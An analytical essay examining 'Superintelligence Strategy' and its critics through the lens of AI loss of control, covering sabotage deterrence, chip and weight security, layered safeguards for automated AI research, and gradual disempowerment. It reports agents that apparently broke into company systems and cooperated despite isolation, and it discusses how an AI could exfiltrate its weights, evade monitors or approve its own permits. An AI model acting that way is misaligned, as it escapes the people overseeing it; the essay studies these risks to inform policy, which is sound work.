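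Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, argued in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres, which leaves less for research. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state also has a reason to choose safer ones. Even a state that ignores every warning would reveal its intentions by doing so.

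The payoff example from the previous section shows how both sides can be right. With a 5 percent chance of losing control, the lone builder expected to gain 19 and lose 5, a net gain of 14. If rivals will try to sabotage the project and have a 60 percent chance of success, the net gain falls to 5.6. The threat doesn't deter the builder unless the project itself costs more than that. But the chance of losing control falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, because sabotage would usually stop the superintelligence from being built. Sabotage that only delays the project has to be repeated, and if the builder starts again after one failure and the saboteurs are as likely to succeed the second time, the chance rises to 3.2 percent.

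Rivals gain from a delay because they can use the time to catch up, but a delay reduces the risk of losing control only to the extent that people use it to learn how to control AI. In his December 2025 review, Delaney measures success by delay. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, about a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these give a chance of roughly 25 percent. If such a delay halved the risk of losing control, which is a generous assumption for six months, MAIM would cut the total risk by about an eighth, for example from 40 percent to 35 percent. The attacks would also add some risk of war.

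A lower risk of losing control is worth having if the added risk of war is small. Delaney makes clear that his figures are judgements, and he points out that the answer depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If that is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing a slowdown may be worth some physical strikes and some danger of escalation, but not if nuclear war is the more likely result.

The lower rungs have drawbacks that people concerned only with the balance of power could overlook. Covert sabotage may leave an AI running that doesn't behave as its builders designed it to, and they might not know. An unsigned comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a rival's model weights is arguably a kind of maiming too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But the theft also gives the AI a second place to escape from.

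The advice against hardening datacentres is riskier still. MAIM depends on foreign hackers being able to get into them, and July's agents got into OpenAI's own systems through the kind of flaw that such hackers look for. Defences against hackers and against such agents are largely the same. A state that reassured its rivals by leaving its laboratories vulnerable would also make it easier for an AI to escape.

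### Companies, allies and level rivals

Great powers threaten each other's governments, but companies do most frontier AI work, at least in the United States. Delaney treats the country as a single decision-maker. He admits that this is a simplification but defends it by arguing that the government would take a larger role once attacks began. Abecassis fears the opposite, that a government worried about falling behind may leave its companies alone because any intervention could make it lose the lead.

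A threat from Beijing affects an American laboratory only if the company believes it or Washington responds by imposing rules. Arnold counts at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States and several more in Europe. If each of twelve had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 22 percent, and stopping one laboratory would lower it only to 20 percent. The laboratories actually differ, and the two or three leaders may account for most of the risk, but nobody can be sure in advance which one will be careless.

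Allies raise a similar problem. They too would have reason to fear a recursion, but it's hard to imagine Britain sabotaging an American datacentre, or the United States striking one in France. An ally would protest instead, and its protest might work better than an attack because the builder has more reason to trust an ally's motives, but MAIM would not make that protest more effective.

The paper's abstract describes rivals responding to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which seems to leave out a company that starts a recursion to make money, or a state that means to share the results. The paper's anonymous defender answers much of this objection by arguing that a recursion counts as a bid for dominance whatever its purpose, because a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous lead in ability. By the same reasoning, a state has less incentive to maim a rival when it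 is confident that the gap between them will stay small.

If two powers ran intelligence recursions side by side and each was sure of keeping up, they would have little reason to fear domination and so little reason to attack. Both could still lose control of what they built, and two recursions would mean twice as many chances for an accident. The threat of sabotage would then depend on the fear of losing control alone, and competing governments have seldom gone to war over a danger they were both creating.

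### Whether the threat adds to the danger

The RAND critics think that MAIM would make things worse. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their main arguments. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could trust its intelligence enough to start a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack. Because the critical moment would be hard to recognise, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what the RAND critics had called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes the same spiral, in which each side expects the other to attack a rival that seems close to success, and so has a reason to attack first.

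Wildeford and Delaney add that threats can deter the saboteur too. A 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American position as proof that vague threats work. If they do, this one should also deter a Chinese official who is considering a cyberattack on an American datacentre.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these objections apply to racing towards superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states to attack early with or without a doctrine, and that clear thresholds and inspections would make such attacks rarer. They also reject the charge that the threat is aggressive, since they see the state that seeks total dominance as the coercive one. They answer the objection that attacks on datacentres are unthinkable by noting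 that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist anyway, and their point about norms is fair. They say much less about how developers would behave while expecting an attack. A laboratory that feared sabotage would have reasons to work in secret, admit fewer outside evaluators, and finish quickly, each of which makes it harder to keep control. Hardening would slow the laboratory down, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but security and safety would then compete for the same budget and staff.

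Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. Each would also keep up with the other's progress, watch for dangerous incidents, and make its society and datacentres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Mazarr reasons that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no state will face a sudden prospect of subjugation. He expects loss-of-control incidents, some of them serious, but as separate dangers that a well-prepared country can absorb.

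This would be a safer plan than MAIM if he is right about the pace and size of the incidents. But if an incident can be too large to absorb, resilience helps only with those that come before it, and both RAND proposals remove an outside check on the projects most likely to cause it. People who think loss of control is the dominant risk therefore have reason to reject both MAIM's hair trigger and its RAND critics' alternatives.

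### The record of 2026

By 2026, events had provided a rough test of the argument. Laboratories had publicly announced plans to automate AI research, and Anthropic later told investors that it had met its own threshold for acceleration. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and detailed accounts came out only weeks afterwards. If rivals respond to signs of a recursion or a loss of control, one might expect some evidence that they responded to these events.

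No government publicly threatened to sabotage an AI project in response, and nobody has published evidence that one did so secretly. The closest public cases are American export controls on chips and a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The export controls slow China's AI, but they are trade policy and predate these events. The espionage campaign aimed to steal data, and Anthropic did not describe it as an attempt to hold back anyone's research. Before the summer's incidents, Mazarr's impression was that neither Washington nor Beijing thought in MAIM's terms. He thought American officials were confident of their lead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

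The lack of public reports is weak evidence about covert acts. Well-executed covert sabotage looks like an accident, and a laboratory that discovered an intrusion might not announce it. A private warning from one government to another would also leave no public trace. Ordinary computer failures can also be misread, as in November, when they led an American cabinet secretary to wonder aloud about superintelligence.

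The absence of public threats is stronger evidence about whether MAIM is already the default regime. Suppose someone thought MAIM was as likely as not to be in force, and that if it was, there was a 50 percent chance of a public threat in such a year. A year without one should lower their estimate that MAIM is in force from 50 percent to about 33 percent. If they had put the chance of a threat at only 20 percent, their estimate should fall to about 44 percent, and in neither case would the silence rule out MAIM.

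The laboratories' own conduct is stronger evidence that, whatever rivals were privately prepared to do, the threat of sabotage was not yet shaping the decisions of the people it would need to deter. A company that expected foreign sabotage for automating its research would be unlikely to publish the plan, and a company that told its investors about an acceleration did not seem to fear that the news would bring an attack. In 2026, the threat was not yet common knowledge in thezvi's sense.

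Hendrycks and Khoja could reply, correctly, that their line had not been crossed, since humans still directed the research everywhere. Their prediction that states would attack a full recursion could therefore still be right. But they also recommended that states signal their thresholds early and show "rising discomfort" in small steps before matters became critical. If governments did any of this in 2026, they did not do it publicly. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody could see such threats, and a year and a half later the question was still unanswered.

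### What would have to change

A version of MAIM designed to prevent loss of control would need a different trigger. Instead of a rival's bid for dominance, the trigger would have to be any research in which people no longer meaningfully supervise the AIs that design their successors. It should apply whether the owner is an enemy, an ally or a company, and even if another state is doing the same thing at the same speed. The test would be who can stop the work, who understands the changes, and how soon an alarm reaches someone with authority.

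Such a line is still late, and Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge whether an engineer understands what he approves. But many useful and harmless projects would cross that earlier line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

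A government would also have to apply the line at home, by regulating its own companies rather than sabotaging them. Without such rules, rivals would rightly conclude that it objected only to their recursions and was still racing.

The preferred means of stopping a project would also change. Covert tampering suits a state that wants to slow a rival without a confrontation, but a project that might lose control needs to stop completely, and everyone needs to know that it has stopped. Of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues list, the joint off-switch fits best, because it works on allies and need not look like an act of war. It would have to be out of reach of both the AI and its builder, a demanding requirement after July. Laboratories should give inspectors access and be secure against hackers.

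A halt would need terms for resuming. Without them, it would only postpone the same risk, and the developer might then be in more of a hurry. *Superintelligence Strategy* already allows for a slow recursion under extensive oversight, and the conditions for that could serve as the terms for resuming.

Each of these changes makes the arrangement less like deterrence and more like an agreement enforced by sabotage. This is partly because a rival might believe that a state would risk war over a superintelligence a few weeks from completion, but not over a half-built datacentre or an order for chips. Drawing the line earlier leaves more time to prevent a loss of control but makes the threat of an attack less credible, so an early line would depend mostly on governments accepting it in advance.

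## Keeping AI from rogue actors when the AI itself may be the danger

Threats of sabotage might restrain governments, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect them to restrain terrorists or small pariah states. The nonproliferation pillar is therefore meant to deny these rogue actors the means to do harm. It consists of compute security, which keeps AI chips with approved owners, information security, which keeps model weights from leaking, and AI security, which covers safeguards in and around the AI itself. These measures are mostly aimed at smugglers, thieves, disloyal employees and malicious customers. Only one part of the chapter deals with an AI that its developer cannot control. If loss of control is the dominant risk, that part matters most, and the other measures have to work against an opponent that runs on approved chips inside the developer's network.

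### Chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because they are physical and scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to build a model and its benchmark scores, so a group with few chips should be unable to build a strong model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that anyone selling high-end chips apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit datacentres, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there, and officials would confirm that chips declared obsolete were out of use. Governments could have further controls added through firmware, the code closest to the hardware. By timing signals from several known points, a chip could calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify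 the country it is in, and shut down if it had crossed a forbidden border. The firmware could also require a new cryptographic permit periodically, block connections to chips outside an approved list, or allow the chip to run existing models but not train new ones.

Some chips would still get past the controls, and the aim is only to lower the expected number. That makes sense against terrorists, since a group with fewer chips is weaker. It does much less to prevent an accident at a frontier laboratory, which would probably happen on chips that the laboratory had bought legally and kept at the declared address. Preventing such an accident depends on controlling what the chips do, so the permits, connection limits and training restrictions become more useful and the location check somewhat less.

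Location records become useful again if governments agree to halt some kind of AI research and want to check for cheating, but the records would have to be more complete. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and its records account for 98 percent of them. The missing 100,000 would be a modest problem if they were spread among hundreds of smugglers, but a serious one if the government had put them all in one hidden datacentre.

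### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, mainly to keep computing power from Chinese companies. Some had been renting chips they could not buy, using foreign datacentres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, closed much of that loophole. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply any datacentre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another listed country. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because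 BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there.

Part of the rule could help against loss of control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a datacentre that already has the chips needs new permission if it later starts providing computing power in the restricted way. The American government now regulates how some buyers use chips after the sale, and it could in principle attach other conditions, such as human supervision of automated research. The customer checks are less useful because they are meant to find customers with a Chinese or other listed owner. An escaped agent that rented chips with stolen money through a French shell company might well pass. One copy of a stolen model would also probably run on far fewer than 750 chips.

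Congress may go further on tracking. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The act would require chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips are, through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips. On 3 December Congress was still considering the measure, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry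 Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill would only help locate chips, not switch off those found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Under it, each advanced chip would have to verify an operating licence before connecting, a requirement similar to the permits that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

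On 30 November, Nvidia said that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips. The requirement doesn't apply to American cloud companies. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It is light software that runs on the customer's servers, with no locator or off-switch inside the chip, as World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* points out. It may be good enough to catch a careless smuggler, but it is a weaker check on an AI that has taken over the servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

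### Model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on far less hardware than the developer needed to train it, so chip controls cannot make up for a leak. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be secure against well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees. They recommend ordinary precautions such as multi-factor authentication and giving access only to staff who need it. They would also let developers run stricter background checks than the law now allows and have security agencies warn developers about hackers' methods.

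Superintelligence Strategy considers security against the most capable states implausible and says it could take years of extreme effort. According to the paper, Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would have trouble passing security vetting. Expelling the Chinese researchers would send their skills abroad, and those who remained would have to move to an isolated site. Rivals might also see such a programme as preparation for a bid for dominance. The paper argues that theft of model weights by a superpower may be much less dangerous than publishing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists could also use the published weights.

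An AI trying to steal its own weights would already be inside the datacentre, and many copies of it could look for a way out at once. OpenAI's Astra had also reached the top cyber level in the company's own framework by September, so security designed to stop well-funded terrorists may be too weak for a datacentre that houses such a model.

Most of the obstacles to superpower-proof security don't apply to an AI insider. A developer can restrict an AI without screening staff by nationality or moving them to the desert. It could, for example, cap the rate at which data leaves a research cluster. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take about 18 days, which gives people some time to notice. The cap would have to sit in equipment that the AI could not reconfigure, and it would annoy researchers who need to move large files, but it would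 be much less disruptive than losing a large share of the staff.

People could also help an AI escape. Hendrycks and colleagues mention insiders who might leak weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology or because they think AIs should be free. They quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", though holding that view is very different from stealing a model. Background checks that look for foreign ties or terrorist sympathies would probably miss someone who leaked a model to free it.

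A rival state that steals weights gets the model without most of its safeguards. The effects of the developer's training are stored in the weights, although the thief can undo them. The monitoring, the isolation and the staff who understand the system stay with the developer. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of losing control of a model and a less careful thief has an independent 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 19 percent. The theft adds less risk if the thief would soon have built an equally dangerous model anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues can be fairly relaxed about theft by a superpower because they want several responsible states to have powerful AI. Someone who ranks loss of control first has to ask how carefully each new owner would run the model.

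The higher standard should not extend to expelling foreign researchers, though. They would keep working in other countries, perhaps at laboratories with weaker safeguards, which might raise the risk of losing control. Developers could instead aim for state-level protection of the machines that hold the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain hidden backdoors. A real backdoor might give the developer some control over a stolen or escaped copy, but it might also give a hacker who found it the same control over the developer's own systems.

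### Published weights

Good security does not help when a developer publishes a model's weights on purpose. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards or retrain the model on dangerous data, and nobody can take the release back. Someone who wanted to unleash an agent would then need only the computers to run it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists. This ban is too narrow to address loss of control. In an appendix they name sophisticated hacking, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research as the three abilities that should drive policy, but their conclusion calls for limits on open-weight models with advanced virology or hacking skills and leaves out automated research. A model that could do AI research by itself would be dangerous to publish even if it knew no biology, because anyone with enough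 chips could use it to start a recursion. The evidence on biology is also thinner, at least for novices, since the 2026 trial found no clear benefit to them.

A broader limit would also hinder safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that published weights can help this research. They let outsiders study a model's internals without the developer's permission, which matters more if loss of control is the dominant risk. Developers could keep much of that benefit by publishing models some way behind the frontier. How far behind is hard to decide, since users can improve a model after its release.

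The American measures of late 2026 make no such distinction. The November rule removed a Biden administration export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS says the government never enforced the regulation containing this control, so the change probably made little practical difference. The bills in the Senate's defence package cover chips and chipmaking machines. None of these measures stops a developer from publishing the weights of a model that can hack or do research on its own.

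### Safeguards against misuse

When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor and limit what they do. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training models to refuse dangerous requests, scanning both requests and answers, and adding "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Developers would also check who their customers are, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. They report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. thezvi is not yet convinced, and writes that no developer has stopped users from tricking its AI into misbehaving without crippling the AI's ordinary usefulness.

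These safeguards are worth having whichever risk is largest, but they do little about an AI that causes trouble unprompted. The agents in July had received an ordinary test, so a filter for malicious requests would have found nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government tests of whether a model could help people make weapons. Officials with access to models for those tests could also check whether a model tries to escape or deceives its overseers, which would extend the programme to loss of control at fairly small extra cost.

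### Safeguards for a recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues combine two ways of controlling an individual AI. Output control rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour, which they compare to teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board. Representation control changes the model's internal activity directly. They think the two together give reasonable though imperfect control over present systems if developers apply them carefully. A recursion is harder to control because a changing population of AIs can produce results that no single AI intended, much as large organisations of well-meaning people do.

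They suggest several layers of protection for anyone who attempts one:

- **Model-level control** would limit the AIs' hacking ability, keep them on short-term tasks and make them more honest and more deferential to humans.
- **Isolation**, which they call boxing, would cut the datacentre off from outside networks, confine the AIs to artificial environments and restrict what they know about their situation.
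- **Monitoring** would use lie detectors on the AIs' internal activity, forecasts of when safeguards might fail, and AIs that inspect one another's code and data.
- **Human review** would be the last backstop.

The safeguards are meant to lower the chance of an accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not claim they would eliminate it, and it expects that AIs would have to help improve the safeguards as the AI population changed.

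Layers work best when they fail independently. If four layers each independently miss a tenth of dangerous acts, only one act in 10,000 gets past them all. But if 1 percent of dangerous acts are undetectable by any layer, about one in 100 gets through, however well the layers handle the rest. Copies of one model that check each other's work are likely to miss the same things, and they might also cooperate, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July.

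Human reviewers don't share the AIs' blind spots, but they are by far the slowest layer. In the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the AIs do the work of a million researchers. If one reviewer could check the work of ten researchers, a staff of 200 would cover 0.2 percent of it. To review everything, the company would need 100,000 reviewers or would have to slow the project 500-fold. If it kept the same staff and speed and reviewed work at random, an AI that needed 50 separate steps to sabotage its successor would have about a 90 percent chance that nobody looked at any of them.

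Hendrycks and colleagues accept that thorough review would limit the AI's research to human speed. Testing the other safeguards also uses chips that could otherwise speed up the research, and they expect competition to tempt developers to cut back on both review and testing. They call a recursion project "currently ill-advised", so their list of safeguards is best read as a minimum for a project they would rather nobody tried yet.

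thezvi argues that good answers to the control problem would be a case for going ahead instead of for deterrence. He is right if the good answers are also cheap. If they worked but slowed research 500-fold, a developer who skipped them would be far ahead within weeks, and everyone else would still need a way to stop that developer.

### The developer as a legitimate actor

Much of the nonproliferation pillar would still apply if the strategy put loss of control first. Smuggling controls and customer screening could stay as they are. But weight security would have to protect against the AI as well as states, limits on publication would have to cover autonomous research, and the safeguards for an intelligence recursion would have to become compulsory. Hendrycks and colleagues write only that a recursion project "could consider implementing" them.

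That wording is much weaker than what Superintelligence Strategy proposes for chip sellers, who would need licences, and datacentre owners, who would face inspections. It argues against licensing AI developers because best practices can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, it would presume developers partly responsible when someone maliciously uses their AI to do great harm. This is a reasonable way to improve misuse filters, but the liability, as described, doesn't cover accidents. Extending it to them would still not cover the worst ones, which would leave no survivors to sue.

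A developer with licensed chips, secure weights and well-screened customers could therefore meet every nonproliferation requirement and still lose control of its AI. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent, and the chance that a rogue actor unleashes a dangerous agent is 5 percent. Perfect nonproliferation would cut the combined risk from 14.5 percent to 10 percent. American chip policy has a similar limit. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new licence requirement in the five Asian and Latin American countries, as long as the government receives certain reports. An American laboratory can build a large datacentre in Malaysia without that licence. The exemption makes sense if the concern is diversion to China, but not if the concern is what the laboratory might build there.

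The tools for closing the gap are mostly in the chapter already. A government could refuse to renew the permits on a developer's chips, or block those chips from training new models, until inspectors confirmed that people were supervising the research. Foster's planned bill, which is meant to stop smuggling, would create something like the necessary system. The permit system would become a target, because whoever controlled it could shut down a country's AI, and a capable AI might try to approve its own permits. Companies would also resist. Some people already denounce ordinary chip enforcement as a global surveillance state, thezvi notes, though he dismisses the charge because many industries live with similar rules. Requiring permits for the research of a country's own leading companies would go further than the chip controls he was defending, and governments that see those companies as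 their best hope against a rival would be reluctant to do it.

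## Competing for economic and military strength when speed raises the risk

The competitiveness pillar covers the national strength that governments hope to get from their AI companies. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly advise states to do more with AI, and sooner. They also put their remedy for the erosion of control in this pillar, although they say competition drives that erosion.

### What the pillar contains

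Hendrycks and colleagues support subsidising chip factories at home because the West depends on Taiwan for chips. They report that many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade. They expect an invasion to hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China invests about as much in its own chip industry every year as the United States committed in its 2022 subsidy law, the CHIPS Act. They also want easier visas for AI scientists, and want this issue kept separate from the wider argument over immigration. In a survey they cite, 60 percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave.

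*Superintelligence Strategy* draws on the history of the tank in its military advice. Britain introduced tanks in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically and was ahead by the Second. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an army has to absorb new technology as well as own it. They recommend AI in command and control, AI hacking tools for cyber offence, and a drone supply that does not rely on Chinese parts. They also warn that an officer working at machine speed may simply click "accept, accept, accept", and that a small AI error could grow into a "flash war" before anyone intervened. They would therefore require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, and worry less about approval for each minor engagement.

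The remaining proposals concern law and political stability. AI agents would owe the public reasonable care and would be forbidden to tell overt lies. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to a legal entity with humans behind it, and would refuse to trade with agents that had no such link. Governments would put off deciding whether to give AIs rights, because AIs with property and votes could multiply until they outnumbered people. To soften the effects of automation, governments could tax AI services and pay rebates. They could also give every citizen a digital key to a share of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease.

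### The remedies for erosion

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fiduciary duties for AI agents and AI forecasts for leaders to counter the erosion of control. A fiduciary duty is the kind of obligation a lawyer owes a client. An agent with such a duty would act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest, and tell its user enough to give informed consent to important decisions. Forecasting AIs would estimate how likely a crisis was and how each available policy would change the odds. If AIs from several developers agreed and had good records on earlier questions, leaders would have reason to trust them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that automation will reduce people's control over particular decisions, but they want to protect control over the pivotal ones.

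Both remedies supply information, but a lack of information is only part of the problem. Suppose a loyal agent tells a manager that if she lets agents run her supply chain, in five years the company will not be able to run it without them. She may well agree anyway, because a competitor has already done it and is undercutting her prices, and the company would then lose control even though her consent was informed.

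Asking for consent also takes time. Suppose companies whose managers approve every important decision grow by 5 percent a year, while companies that let their agents decide grow by 20 percent. If the two groups start at equal size, the careful companies' share of the market falls from a half to about 6 percent in 20 years, even if none of them ever changes its policy. The best argument for making the duties legal instead of voluntary is that a law requiring consent in every company would remove this disadvantage. But the law would not bind companies in other countries, and a government worried about its national strength would be under pressure to relax it.

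*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, warns that overseers who get too many approval requests may start approving them by habit. It also describes a "moral crumple zone", in which a company puts people into a chain of decisions mainly to take the blame. Asking less often would help, but in a large organisation the agent would probably choose which decisions are important enough to ask about.

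Forecasts have a similar weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to become cheaper and more accurate than human judgement, and a leader who follows them for that reason has delegated some of her judgement too. A forecast about next year's election can soon be checked, but one about gradual loss of control could not be checked for many years. Forecasts would be more useful to a legislature, or to governments negotiating with each other, than to a single company. If a forecast persuaded enough legislators or governments that they were heading for the same bad outcome, they could agree on rules that none would adopt alone.

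### Why loyal agents may not be enough

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers have received around 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. Governments need citizens' taxes, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, people could still vote and boycott, but states and companies would have less reason to respond. The paper compares such a state to those that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

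People can lose influence even if no AI disobeys. An agent that is loyal to a company helps it replace its staff, and an agent that is loyal to a government helps it manage without its citizens' cooperation. Fiduciary duties apply between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation it serves, so they do little for people who lose influence because somebody else's agent does its job well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that each handover to AI can look reasonable and stay well controlled while the handovers together disempower people. It adds that market forces do little to check this, because losses such as the dignity of work barely count as business risks.

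Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AIs may own, but they expect these to be stopgaps. The more expensive a rule is to follow, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that do not. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A national strategy for competitiveness cannot provide the international coordination that they say any success will depend on.

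*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is debatable, because mass unemployment or a series of accidents might turn voters against automation while they could still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would weaken such a backlash. Fear of a foreign rival would weaken it further, since a government could present automation as a matter of national survival.

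Estimates of this risk vary as widely as estimates of sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch as giving a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes and still 5 percent with pragmatic measures, because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. These are individual judgements, but someone who agreed with Critch would consider gradual erosion of control the largest part of the overall risk of losing it, and would find forecasts and fiduciary duties a weak response.

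### The measures one by one

Domestic chip factories protect the supply from a war over Taiwan, but they also add computing power unless they merely replace Taiwan's output. Protecting the supply could lower the risk of losing control, since a government cut off from new chips might race recklessly with those it had left. For example, if there were a 20 percent chance of a war that would raise the risk of losing control by 10 percentage points, and domestic factories would halve that increase, they would lower the overall risk by 1 point (0.2 × 5). If the extra chips raised it by more than 1 point, the factories would increase the risk on balance. Nobody knows either figure, but developers who buy every chip they can get will probably use most of the new ones.

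Inspectors can monitor chips more easily when they are made in only a few places, and each country that follows the advice to build its own factories adds another. But a government that subsidises a factory can set conditions, such as requiring the renewable permits that would let inspectors halt a dangerous project. Someone who considers loss of control the most serious risk could support new factories on those terms, but should be wary of them otherwise.

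Visas for AI scientists are close to neutral for worldwide risk. They mostly move researchers from one country to another, so their effect depends on whether laboratories in the new country are more careful than those in the old one. They might also speed up the leading companies somewhat.

Drones and other military uses of AI mostly add to the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an escaped AI could hack humanoid robots and use them to make and spread biological weapons, and they regard large-scale production of drones and robots as nearly inevitable. More of these machines would give such an AI more to seize. An AI agent built to hack foreign networks could also escape its own. Automated forces would also remove one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

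In command and control, the proposal to reserve human approval for serious attacks is sensible, but it relies on software to identify them. An officer who has to approve 2,000 actions in a ten-hour shift has 18 seconds for each. If he reviews only the 20 most serious, he has half an hour for each, but he will not see any serious ones that the software wrongly classified as minor. This safeguard therefore works only if people also check a sample of the actions classified as minor.

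The legal measures help. Identifiers would hinder an unleashed agent, since honest agents would refuse to deal with it, although a skilled hacker might steal another agent's identity. Withholding property and voting rights from AIs blocks an especially direct way for humans to lose influence. These measures still leave a gap when an agent outlives its owner or never had one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the law currently deals with harm by finding a responsible principal, and it leaves the problem of agents without one to lawmakers.

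Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving citizens keys to computing power as a response to automation, and this may be the best measure against erosion. They compare the keys to workers' power to withhold their labour. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the keys would make the economy depend on people again. Rebates would not, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them. The keys would have to cover a lot of computing power to matter, since workers now have a claim on more than half of national income. A government could also cancel the keys, and people who needed the income from renting out their share might never dare to withhold that share. Even so, the keys are the only proposal in the pillar that would directly replace the bargaining power people lose.

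### Rivalry over chips and drones instead of superintelligence

The best defence of the competitiveness pillar is that states will compete anyway, and some kinds of competition are safer than others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superpowers can direct their rivalry into chip production and drones instead of each seeking a monopoly on capable AI. As AI made countries richer, their leaders would have more to lose from conflict and might be more willing to cooperate. That could lead to the slow, supervised recursion the paper allows for, with an agreed division of the benefits.

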